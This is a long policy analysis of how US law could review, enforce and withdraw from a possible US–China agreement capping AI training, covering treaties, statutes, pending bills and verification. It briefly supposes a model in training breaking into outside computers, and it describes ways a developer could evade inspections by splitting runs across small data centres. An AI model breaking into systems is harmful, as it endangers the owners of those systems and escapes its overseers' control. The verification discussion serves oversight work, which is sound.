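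If the ban becomes law, the president will lose control of the most valuable thing he could offer Beijing. He could still offer H200s, subject to review, but Roll Call reported that their sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Beijing does appear to care about the wider restrictions, which it denounced in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). To include Blackwell chips in a deal during the ban, the president would need a new statute, and Congress could vote on the whole deal then.

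Some of the bill's opponents say it would intrude on the president's authority over foreign affairs. Khawam answers that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and that the president controls exports only because Congress has delegated that task to him. This is a good defence of a law about chip licences, but it would be weaker for a law meant to stop a president from making a promise about AI that involved no trade.

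The act covers chip licences, so a deal that limited American AI without sending any chips to China would not trigger it. A law to review the deal itself would need several further provisions. The suggestions below are based on the existing review laws, and no bill described above contains them.

### Which promises to cover

The definition of an agreement in the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) is a good starting point because it includes political commitments and side agreements, which an AI law would also need to cover. Jonas and Davidson (2022), in *A Sheep in Wolf's Clothing*, criticize INARA overall but acknowledge that it entitled Congress to see far more material than it normally receives, even for binding executive agreements.

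Part of INARA's definition refers to promises "to take action", but a cap on training is a promise to refrain from something, so an AI law should explicitly include promises of restraint. It should also cover oral understandings and matching announcements, since the September and Shenzhen understandings had no published joint text. Requiring that Congress receive a written summary of any oral promise within five days would prevent a president from avoiding review by not putting the promise in writing.

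A law that covered every agreement "related to AI" would be too broad, because it would include research exchanges and ordinary trade deals. Congress could limit it to promises that restrict training or military uses of AI, admit foreign inspectors, or ease chip controls in return for such promises. Emergency channels could be exempt, because neither country would benefit from a 30-day wait before the two governments could warn each other. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that James Walkinshaw, a House Democrat from Virginia, said in November that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its systems any more than Americans do.

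The definition should not depend on a fixed number of FLOP. If the law covered only caps below 10²⁵, for example, negotiators could avoid review by setting a cap just above that figure.

### Approval or disapproval

A disapproval rule like INARA's would let 34 senators protect an agreement. Jonas and Davidson suspect that some members who voted for INARA did not realise how little power it gave them. A law requiring approval would shift the burden of winning votes from the agreement's opponents to its supporters. Without a fast procedure, the president would need the same votes as for a congressional-executive agreement.

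A review law for AI limits could follow the model of the nuclear cooperation law. Congress could set conditions for the limits, such as equal caps, a right to inspect and an expiry date. An agreement that met these conditions would go ahead unless Congress disapproved it, while any other agreement would need a vote of approval. The president would have a reason to negotiate for stronger inspections, because they would make the agreement easier to get through Congress.

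Binding limits on military AI probably belong in the group that needs approval, because silence from Congress would not satisfy section 2573(b).

A review could also lead to a permanent ban if Congress wrote its objections into law. Khawam argues that a statutory ban on chip exports may outlast the reasons for it, while a procedure for reviewing exports can adapt as circumstances change. This is also a reason to review AI limits case by case, since nobody knows what training will require in five years.

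### Who certifies that the limits can be checked

INARA has the secretary of state assess verification, though the State Department will often have negotiated the agreement. Much of the relevant knowledge about AI is in other agencies. The Commerce Department handles chip exports, the Energy Department runs laboratories with very large computers, and the intelligence agencies would look for hidden data centres. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has sometimes required several agencies to agree before the executive branch certifies something. Mast's chip amendment partly does this, and also allows for a separate assessment by the director of national intelligence.

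If every agency had to agree, each one would have a veto. A better rule might let the president certify the agreement alone but require him to send Congress any agency's written dissent.

The certification should also state how quickly inspectors could detect a breach. Under the worked example's assumptions, 1,000 H100 chips would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in about 12 days. Inspectors who visited once a month could arrive after a forbidden run had finished, even if they were certain to find evidence of it. Congress would need to know whether monitoring between visits could reveal the run before it finished.

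### How long the review could last

A month's delay would weaken a cap only slightly. If training methods keep improving at their recent rate, a fixed cap loosens by about 9 percent in 30 days. It loosens by about 90 percent in seven months, roughly the length of the delay for the Russian nuclear agreement. A law for AI should therefore measure the review period in calendar days, as INARA does, and give resolutions a fast procedure so that Congress can vote within that period.

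Some promises would have to take effect in less than 30 days. For example, if a model in training began breaking into outside computers, the two governments might agree to stop all similar runs while they investigated. An emergency exception could let the president carry out such a promise immediately, within his existing powers, but the promise would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it.

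The exception should not extend to chip deliveries, because a president cannot recover chips after they reach China, just as the Treasury could not recover Iran's oil revenue in 2026. He can end a pause if Congress objects, though the developers will have lost some time.

If the agreement let officials change the cap later, reviewing every adjustment would be too slow. The law could exempt changes within a range Congress had already reviewed.

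### Who could sue

Nobody had a clear right to sue over the Iranian oil licence. AI limits could produce a better plaintiff, because a company ordered to stop a training run would have an obvious injury. It could ask a court to cancel the order on the grounds that the president had skipped the review.

A lawsuit over chips would be harder. An American developer might argue that illegal sales had strengthened a Chinese competitor, but it would have to show that it was likely to lose business as a result. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts the Commerce Department's licensing decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people usually use to challenge federal agencies. Mast's amendment would put chip review in the part of the export control law that the exemption covers. Congress could lift the exemption for violations of the review, but it could not let someone sue who had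 suffered no concrete harm.

A review law could also make exporters more cautious by voiding any licence the department issued before the review ended. A chipmaker that shipped under a void licence would risk penalties from a later administration. The company could argue that it had relied on the government's approval, but its lawyers might still advise waiting out the 30 days.

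## Making the limits binding on American companies

Even if the Senate approved an AI treaty with China by 67 votes, an American company could still lawfully train a model above the treaty's cap the next day. The treaty would bind the United States as a country. To stop the company, the government would need a domestic legal rule against the training run, usually a statute.

### When a treaty is also domestic law

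The Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but judges can apply some of them only after Congress passes a statute. The Federalist Society's *Medellin v. Texas, Part I* traces the distinction to *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), in which Chief Justice John Marshall separated treaties "equivalent to an act of the legislature" from those that "the legislature must execute". The case concerned land that Spain had granted before it ceded Florida. In the English text of the treaty, the grants "shall be ratified and confirmed", which Marshall read as a promise that Congress would confirm them. Four years later the Court looked at the Spanish text, in which the grants would "remain" confirmed, and decided that the treaty needed no statute.

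The wording also mattered in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), in which George W. Bush failed to make state courts follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. The police had never told him that a treaty entitled him to contact his consulate, and the international court ruled that the United States had to reconsider his case. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with that court's judgments. The U.S. Supreme Court read those words as a promise that the political branches would act, so American judges could not enforce the judgment themselves. The Supreme Court also gave weight to the executive branch's consistent view that the treaties involved did not create law for American courts.

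Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. The International Court of Justice later found that the United States had breached its obligations, although the execution was legal under American law.

An AI treaty might not bind American companies until Congress passed a law to carry it out. A judge would probably read the ban in MIRI's draft as a promise by each government to pass such a law. Negotiators could instead write that "no person may train" a banned model, which looks more like a rule for courts to apply. But the Senate could still declare the treaty non-self-executing, as it has often done with human rights treaties. Most American lawyers also think that only a statute can create a federal crime or spend public money, so a cap with penalties and paid inspectors would need a statute either way.

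### Congress's power to carry out a treaty

Congress can regulate most private training runs under its power over commerce. A treaty might also let it regulate runs that are hard to call commercial, such as a university's.

In *Missouri v. Holland*, the Supreme Court held that if a treaty is valid, Congress can pass the laws needed to carry it out. The case concerned a law protecting migratory birds, which Congress passed after a treaty with Great Britain. Two federal courts had struck down an earlier bird-protection law because they thought the subject belonged to the states.

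*Bond v. United States* (2014) tested how far that goes. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the property of a friend who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, under the law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned her conviction. Six justices read the law as not covering an ordinary local assault, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to take over such cases from the states. They did not reconsider *Holland*. Justice Antonin Scalia would have rejected its rule, arguing that Congress's power to help the president make treaties does not extend to carrying them out.

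If a later Court adopted Scalia's view, the commerce power would still support a cap on commercial developers, but a cap on pure research would be in more doubt. After *Bond*, a law against "any training run" above the cap would leave judges to decide whether Congress had meant to include a university laboratory or a company adjusting an existing model. Congress could avoid that by naming them in the law.

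### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest American precedent for limiting private industry through an agreement with a rival. It bans chemical weapons and opens commercial chemical plants to international inspectors. It also requires each government to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do what the convention forbids the government itself to do.

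The Senate consented to the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions, and it took effect five days later. Within a month, the Senate passed a bill to implement it. The House combined the implementing law with sanctions on foreigners who helped Iran's missile programme, and Bill Clinton vetoed the combined bill in June 1998 because of the sanctions. Congress then put the implementing law into a large spending act, which Clinton signed on 21 October 1998. International inspectors started visiting private American plants only in 2000, after the Commerce Department had written the regulations.

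The United States was therefore a party to the convention for almost 18 months without a law to carry it out. If an AI agreement had a gap of the same length, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could, on the worked example's assumptions, complete more than 4,000 training runs that broke the agreement but were legal for the company under US law.

When the Senate consented to the Genocide Convention in February 1986, it instead declared that the president would not ratify until Congress had passed the implementing law, which took until November 1988. The United States thus avoided a period of breach. In a deal with China, though, waiting for Congress would presumably delay the Chinese cap too.

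The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention makes it a crime to develop, produce or possess a chemical weapon. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities must report them and accept inspections. Officials must first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant from a judge. If the owner refuses a "challenge inspection", which another government can request when it suspects a violation, they need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The Senate had made both warrant rules a condition of its consent to ratification.

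An administrative warrant is much easier to get than a criminal search warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a business against the owner's wishes, but that they could get one by showing that the business had been chosen under a neutral plan. An AI law could treat visits to declared data centres in the same way. Getting a warrant to search an undeclared site at China's request would be harder, since Beijing might have to reveal intelligence sources to show an American judge probable cause.

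The 1998 law also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate required that chemical samples taken in the United States stay in the country for analysis. Arms control specialists criticised these exceptions because other governments could copy them. Senators would probably want a similar exception for data centres that do classified work, and China could then claim the same exception for its own data centres.

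Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would count chips and install cameras so that no chips could leave unnoticed. To check for forbidden runs, companies would keep records of what their chips had done, and inspectors might then repeat part of the recorded work in a data centre that both governments trusted.

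Developers would be reluctant to show their code to Chinese inspectors. Slowing the connections between groups of chips, a technique that Scher and Thiergart consider promising, would require inspectors to have physical access to the hardware but not to see the code. With slower connections, a group of 128 chips, for example, could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Most of the other techniques needed years of development when the two researchers wrote.

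An implementing law would have to require the records and the hardware changes as well as access for the inspectors. It would also have to cover fairly small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheating developer could spread a run across data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Under the worked example's low cap, the developer would need only one such site, because 5,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two days.

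### What a president could do under existing statutes

The Trump administration has already used export controls against an American developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government was concerned that users could "jailbreak" the models, meaning get around their safeguards. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after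 Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) calls the export controls unprecedented. The administration regards them as a tool it can use again. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, considered them an appropriate way to deal with uncooperative companies.

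The order shows how quickly a president can act, but it only limited who could use two finished models. The Export Control Reform Act covers transfers of technology to foreigners, including those in the United States, but not what an American company does with its own chips. The department could forbid developers from giving foreign employees the technology for very large training runs. That would hurt any laboratory that relied on those employees, but a company could continue with American staff.

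The act's stated purposes include fulfilling the country's "declared international obligations", so a binding agreement with China would strengthen the president's case for such a rule more than a political commitment would.

Michael treats the 1990s controls on encryption software as a precedent for controlling AI. Cody draws the opposite conclusion, because the Clinton administration loosened those controls once it was clear that officials could not contain published mathematics. Cody's argument is a good one about finished models, which anyone with the file can copy, but it is weaker against a cap on training, which depends on large numbers of chips. Cody accepts that governments can control chips.

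Export controls could at least stop American companies from escaping a domestic cap by moving abroad. A rule the Commerce Department issued shortly before the Shenzhen summit restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

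The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president regulate or prohibit many transactions involving foreign property after declaring a national emergency. Trump used it to impose tariffs in 2025, but the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act did not allow this (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court reasoned that the power to "regulate" imports does not necessarily include the separate power to tax them.

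The ruling does not decide whether IEEPA could support a training cap. A cap is a prohibition, which the act allows, but only where a foreign country or national has an interest in the property. An American company training a model on its own chips may involve no such interest. The emergency must also concern a threat that comes largely from abroad, and a president would have trouble explaining why training in Texas was a foreign threat when the cap was meant to keep a promise to China.

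IEEPA is better suited to regulating foreign customers than American companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using it to make American cloud companies report foreigners who rented their computers to train large models.

Congress passed the **Defense Production Act** in 1950 to increase military production during the Korean War. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers and allocate scarce materials and facilities. He might argue that he was allocating computing power away from large training runs. However, he can control the civilian market for a material only if it is scarce and essential to defence, and if the government could not otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption. An order to leave chips unused would be hard to justify under those conditions.

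The act's powers to gather information are more useful. In 2023 Joe Biden used them in an executive order to require reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Another provision gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government supervises. This defence could protect developers that agreed among themselves to observe a cap. Congress renews most of the act for a few years at a time, so a policy that depended on it could lapse.

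| Part of the worked example | Export controls | IEEPA | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on private training runs | Indirect pressure, through limits on foreign staff and customers | Doubtful unless foreigners have an interest in the run | Reports on large runs, but probably no cap |
| Inspections of data centres | American officials can check that exporters obey the rules | American officials can demand records of covered transactions | American officials can enter premises to administer the act |
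| More chips for China | Yes, within any limits Congress sets | Not needed | Not needed |

None of these statutes gives Chinese inspectors a right to enter a private data centre. Export controls could also hinder inspections, because showing controlled technology to a Chinese official inside the United States can count as an export. The president could solve that problem with a licence, but the inspectors would still need the company's permission or a new law to enter.

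A company that sued over a cap could also cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of great economic and political importance. A national limit on AI training is very likely such a question, and none of the three statutes mentions one.

### The voluntary accord

Trump's main policy towards the developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of all three. The White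 House has since given developers until 31 December to hire the auditors.

The accord does not limit the size of the models companies may train. Trump called it "morally binding", and it contains only a reference to future laws or regulations, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls vague. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start".

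Still, a president who made a political commitment to Beijing could ask the six companies to add a training cap to the accord, and the outside auditors could check the companies' records of chip use. Companies have accepted informal requests before. In June, OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). The controls on Anthropic were in force at the time, so OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused.

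A voluntary cap would work only as long as every capable developer joined it. Five of the six signatories would give up an advantage that a company that hadn't signed could take, and the sixth, Nvidia, would lose chip sales. China would also have no law to cite if a signatory stopped complying.

### The bills in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had published several proposals that would give the government real power over developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have proposed a stricter bill (*AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, Roll Call, 2026).

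| Proposal | Status | Main power over developers | Could it carry a training cap agreed with China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Lori Trahan, a House Democrat | Outside assessments, with no binding federal safety standards | Only with major amendments |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, announced it on 3 December | Approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Not directly, because approval comes after training |
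| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with Democratic and Republican backers in the House | Government evaluators inside companies, and limits on what goes into developing models | Yes, with clearer wording |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Sponsors unveiled it on 23 September | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until new rules exist | It would impose its own limits, whether or not China agreed |

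A bill about AI safety may be a poor way to implement an international cap. Trahan wrote the first version of the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte. That July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the cap in the worked example. The regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it.

Many of the bill's duties also applied only to "large" developers, defined as those with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Its sponsors defended this threshold as a way to spare smaller companies. But about $500,000 of chips would be enough to exceed MIRI's cap, so a law enforcing a cap that low would have to cover companies that this version deliberately exempted from those duties.

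The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to making the limits binding. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on how fast their models' abilities grow or on inputs to their development, such as computing power. But this wording may let companies propose their own bounds, and the centre would need to impose the limit the president had agreed with Xi. Adding a sentence that lets the centre set limits to carry out an international agreement would remove the ambiguity.

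The draft also has a timing problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the draft only after an agreement with China, the United States could repeat the long gap that followed the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Sanders–Casar bill would impose domestic limits first and have its new AI department work with the State Department on an international ban. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. They have a point, because a country that has already stopped has less to offer in a negotiation. But a law already in force would show Beijing that the United States could carry out an agreement, which a president's signature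 alone would not.

Congress could get most of both advantages by enacting the cap in advance but delaying its effect until the president certified that China had adopted the same cap and that inspections had begun. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement in a tariff law, which required the president to suspend duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from countries whose own duties he found unreasonable. None of the four proposals is known to contain such a condition. Any bill that does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse with this Congress, and its sponsors could add the condition if they reintroduce it.

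### What each form would still need

A training cap set by an Article II treaty would need the House as well as the Senate, because Congress would have to pass an implementing bill. A president with 67 senators behind him should be able to get the 60 votes to end debate on that bill. He would also need a majority of the House, which Democrats will control from January 2027. House members could demand changes in return for their votes, much as the House did when it attached the Iran sanctions in 1997. If the president submitted the bill alongside the treaty, he could find out whether he had the votes before he ratified it.

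With a congressional-executive agreement, Congress can approve the limits and make them binding on companies in a single statute. That statute can cap private training, set penalties, provide for warrants and fund the inspectors. This is a considerable advantage over a treaty, because a treaty's supporters have to win the House anyway to pass such rules. Congress could also leave the domestic rules for later, but the president would then need a second statute, as with a treaty.

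A president who made a binding agreement alone would have to rely on the older statutes. He could carry out the commitments on chips and require developers to provide some information. If he also promised the cap and a court struck down his order, the United States would be in breach against its will, and a company that exceeded the cap would have done nothing illegal. His lawyers would probably advise him to promise only to ask Congress for a cap. He could promise more in a political commitment, but it would give him no more power over the companies.

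## How a later president could leave, and how long agreements have lasted

A later president acting alone could probably withdraw the United States from an agreement on AI limits, even if 67 senators had consented to it. The Constitution describes how the country makes treaties, but "it does not say who can unmake them," as the legal scholar Louis Henkin wrote (quoted in Bradley 2018). Presidents have largely settled the question by withdrawing from treaties on their own, and judges have declined to stop them.

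### How presidents came to withdraw alone

For much of the nineteenth century, presidents generally left treaties only with permission from Congress or the Senate. In 1846 Congress authorised James Polk to end the agreement under which the United States and Britain shared the Oregon territory. In the twentieth century presidents increasingly gave notice of withdrawal on their own authority, and Congress rarely objected because most of the treaties were minor.

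In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would recognise the People's Republic of China and end its 1954 treaty to defend Taiwan, which either side could leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of either two-thirds of the Senate or majorities in both houses, but an appeals court reversed the ruling.

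The Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of *Goldwater v. Carter* in December 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty lapsed. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that judges should leave to the elected branches. Lewis Powell thought courts could decide such a dispute, but only after Congress had formally opposed the president. Only William Brennan decided whether Carter had acted lawfully, and he sided with Carter on the narrow ground that ending the treaty was part of recognising Beijing.

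The Supreme Court has never held that presidents may withdraw from a treaty on their own, but presidents have acted as though they may. In December 2001, George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States was leaving the 1972 ABM Treaty. Thirty-two House members sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case, ruling that they lacked standing and that the dispute was a political question.

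Donald Trump gave notice in February 2019 that the United States was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1988 by 93 votes to 5. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Trump's main reason was a Russian missile that broke the ban, but his officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles without limit. A president wanting to leave an AI agreement could make the same complaint about any capable country outside it.

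### Laws that restrict withdrawal

Congress has tried to delay or prevent presidents' withdrawals from treaties. The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. In December 2019 Congress passed a law that required the secretaries of state and defence to notify it at least 120 days before the United States gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty. Trump objected to the provision when he signed the law. He announced the withdrawal on 21 May 2020 and gave the other members notice the next day, without waiting the 120 days.

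That September, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the waiting period was unconstitutional. They argued that the president alone conducts diplomacy and carries out treaties, and that this power includes withdrawing from a treaty under its own terms.

The delay would have given Joe Biden the chance to cancel the withdrawal. If the administration had notified Congress on 21 May and waited 120 days, it could not have given the other members notice until 18 September. The treaty required six months' notice, so the United States would have remained a member until March 2021, two months after Biden took office. Instead, it left on 22 November 2020.

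In December 2023 Congress barred the president from taking the United States out of NATO without either the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law also prohibits spending money on a withdrawal. Marco Rubio, now Trump's secretary of state, was one of its two main sponsors.

If a president defied the NATO law, his power would be at its "lowest ebb" under Justice Jackson's framework, and Powell's objection to Goldwater's lawsuit would no longer apply. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) cites a 2019 essay by Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, who accept that presidents can withdraw when Congress is silent. They argued that a president's authority "would be much less certain" if a statute banned withdrawal, and thought such a ban would make judges more likely to decide the case. The president's lawyers would answer with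 the reasoning of the Open Skies opinion, which no court has endorsed.

Congress could put a similar ban in the statute that makes AI limits binding on companies. The best time to pass one would be when the agreement is new, because the president who negotiated it would want to reassure China and so would have a reason to sign a law restricting his successors. The ban might also be easier to enforce in court than the NATO law, because a chipmaker that lost Chinese sales because of an unlawful withdrawal could show a financial injury, which members of Congress usually cannot.

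But a president could undermine an AI agreement without leaving it, by finding reasons to refuse chip licences or restrict inspectors' visits. A ban on formal withdrawal would not prevent this, though China could accuse the United States of a breach.

### Leaving an agreement that both houses approved

Lawyers disagree about whether a president has the same freedom to end a congressional-executive agreement. The law professors John Yoo and Julian Ku argue that he does not. Joel Trachtman argues only that a president cannot end such agreements when they concern commerce, and takes no position on the rest. They rely largely on Congress's power over foreign commerce. If the president needs Congress's authority to make a trade agreement, they see no reason why he should be able to end it alone.

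Bradley disagrees, arguing that anyone who accepts that presidents can leave Article II treaties has no good reason to treat congressional-executive agreements differently. Congress has also approved many agreements that allow withdrawal on notice, and the Trade Act of 1974 requires such a clause in agreements made under it. If Congress approves a text that lets "a party" withdraw and does not specify who decides for the United States, a president can plausibly claim that the decision is his.

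Oona Hathaway argued in *Treaties' End* that presidents would generally find it harder to leave a congressional-executive agreement than a treaty. That may be true politically, since both houses have a stake in the agreement, but the legal protection is too uncertain for China to rely on. Congress could remove most of the uncertainty by stating in the approving statute who may give notice of withdrawal and when.

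### Why the domestic law survives

Withdrawing from a treaty leaves domestic statutes in force. The Supreme Court noted in *INS v. Chadha* that the Constitution requires the same procedure for repealing a law as for enacting it. If the United States left the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, an American who made a chemical weapon would still be committing a crime under the 1998 law that implements the convention. A self-executing treaty provision, however, is law only because the treaty is in force, so it lapses when the treaty ends.

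Congress can also make a statute depend on an agreement. The law that carried out the North American Free Trade Agreement provided that its main trade provisions would cease to apply to any country that left. Congress would probably want a similar clause for a training cap. American companies would ask for one, because without it they would have to keep obeying the cap after the United States had released China from its obligations.

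A cap on pure research at universities might not survive withdrawal from an AI treaty, even if Congress wanted to keep it. If Congress had relied on the treaty to impose the cap, as *Missouri v. Holland* may allow, a university could argue that the law had lost its constitutional basis. Commercial developers could not make that argument, because the cap on them would rest on the commerce power.

A president who opposed the cap could also leave it in place but stop enforcing it. Developers would then have to decide whether to start a training run above the cap that might last into the next administration, which could prosecute them.

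### The climate convention and the problem of rejoining

The United States has not yet completed its most recent withdrawal from a major Senate-approved treaty, the UN climate convention, which George H. W. Bush ratified in 1992. Trump ordered the withdrawal on 7 January 2026 in a memorandum that covered 66 international organisations and treaties, according to the World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). Scientific American traces the decision to a February 2025 order that required Rubio to identify treaties "contrary to the interests of the United States". A later president could likewise withdraw from an AI agreement and many others in a single memorandum.

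The administration notified the United Nations on 27 February 2026 that the United States was withdrawing from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Withdrawal takes a year, so the United States remains a party until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), the notice sent to the convention's other members. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that no other country has announced that it wants to leave.

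The United States has joined and left the 2015 Paris Agreement much more easily. Barack Obama joined it without a Senate vote, and Trump left in November 2020. Biden rejoined on 19 February 2021, and a second withdrawal under Trump took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. To rejoin, Biden only had to send the United Nations a document, which he did on his first day in office, and wait 30 days.

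American lawmakers at the UN climate talks in Turkey this November promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). But only parties to the UN climate convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. Once the US withdrawal from the convention is complete, a future president who wants to return to the agreement will have to rejoin the convention first, and it is unclear whether that will require another two-thirds vote of the Senate.

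The law professor Jean Galbraith argued in *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) that a later president can rejoin the convention without asking the Senate again. In her view, a president who withdraws undoes only a previous president's ratification, and the Senate's resolution consenting to membership remains usable because it has no expiry date. The International Labour Organization is a partial precedent. The United States joined it under a joint resolution of 1934 and left in 1977, and President Carter rejoined in 1980 without a new resolution.

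The opposing view is that the Senate consented to only one ratification, which George H. W. Bush completed in 1992. On Galbraith's theory, a president in 2029 could bind the country using the votes of senators who had mostly retired or died. Presidents could also alternate between leaving and rejoining for decades without asking the Senate again. This is a serious objection, but a president who withdraws alone raises much the same problem by discarding the Senate's decision. Nobody has tested the theory on an Article II treaty of this importance. Biden might have tried it with Open Skies, but his administration told Russia in May 2021 that it would not rejoin.

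Galbraith's argument would help much less with a two-party AI treaty. The climate convention will still exist after the United States leaves, with nearly 200 members and a procedure for joining. If the United States left a treaty whose only other party was China, the treaty would end, and a later president would have nothing to rejoin. The president could offer China the same text, but China might ask for better terms, and any change would weaken the president's claim that the Senate had already consented. A treaty open to other countries would be easier to rejoin. The Senate could also state in its original resolution whether its consent would still apply after a withdrawal.

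Withdrawal may also make it harder to find the votes to rejoin. Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* reports that Republican support for the Paris Agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower in a February 2025 survey than before that year's withdrawal announcement. The researchers believe this is because the president's supporters took his decision as evidence that the agreement was not worth defending.

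### How long agreements have lasted

Presidents can legally leave most agreements, but they usually don't. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), by the law professor Julian Nyarko, is the best-known attempt to measure whether legal form affects how long an agreement lasts. Nyarko used *Treaties in Force*, a list the State Department normally publishes every year, to track agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. His data contain 6,148 agreements for the period up to 2000, about twice as many as Hathaway had found.

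He used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. He counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the State Department's list, and estimated the risk of this happening in a given year to an agreement that had lasted until then. Small differences in the annual risk add up. If one kind of agreement had a 2 percent chance of ending each year and another had a 4 percent chance, about 67 percent of the first kind would last 20 years, but only 44 percent of the second.

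Nyarko found that treaties last significantly longer than executive agreements. The difference remained after he accounted for the president in office, the subject, the partner country and whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress. He suggested that presidents might use treaties to offer other governments a more durable promise.

Nyarko's comparison is less useful for choosing between treaties and agreements that Congress approves after negotiation, both of which need a vote on a finished text. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*, points out that these two kinds may last about equally long. The agreements that end sooner are mostly those Congress authorised in advance. Nyarko looked for agreements Congress approved afterwards by taking a list of statutes and searching for matching agreements from the two years before each one, but found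 few. The data also cannot reliably separate agreements the president made alone from the much larger number that rested on a statute.

The main objection, from Koremenos (2019) in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, is that Nyarko left out the most important variable, how long the governments intended each agreement to run. The United States and Taiwan, for example, made four agreements on surplus farm goods between 1957 and 1967, each with different quantities and products. Such agreements were never meant to last, and they drop off the State Department's list one after another although the cooperation continues.

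The same problem arises with treaties. START, the 1991 treaty that cut Soviet and American long-range nuclear forces, ran its full 15 years and expired in December 2009, and New START replaced it. Nyarko's method counts START as ended, just as if a president had abandoned it partway through.

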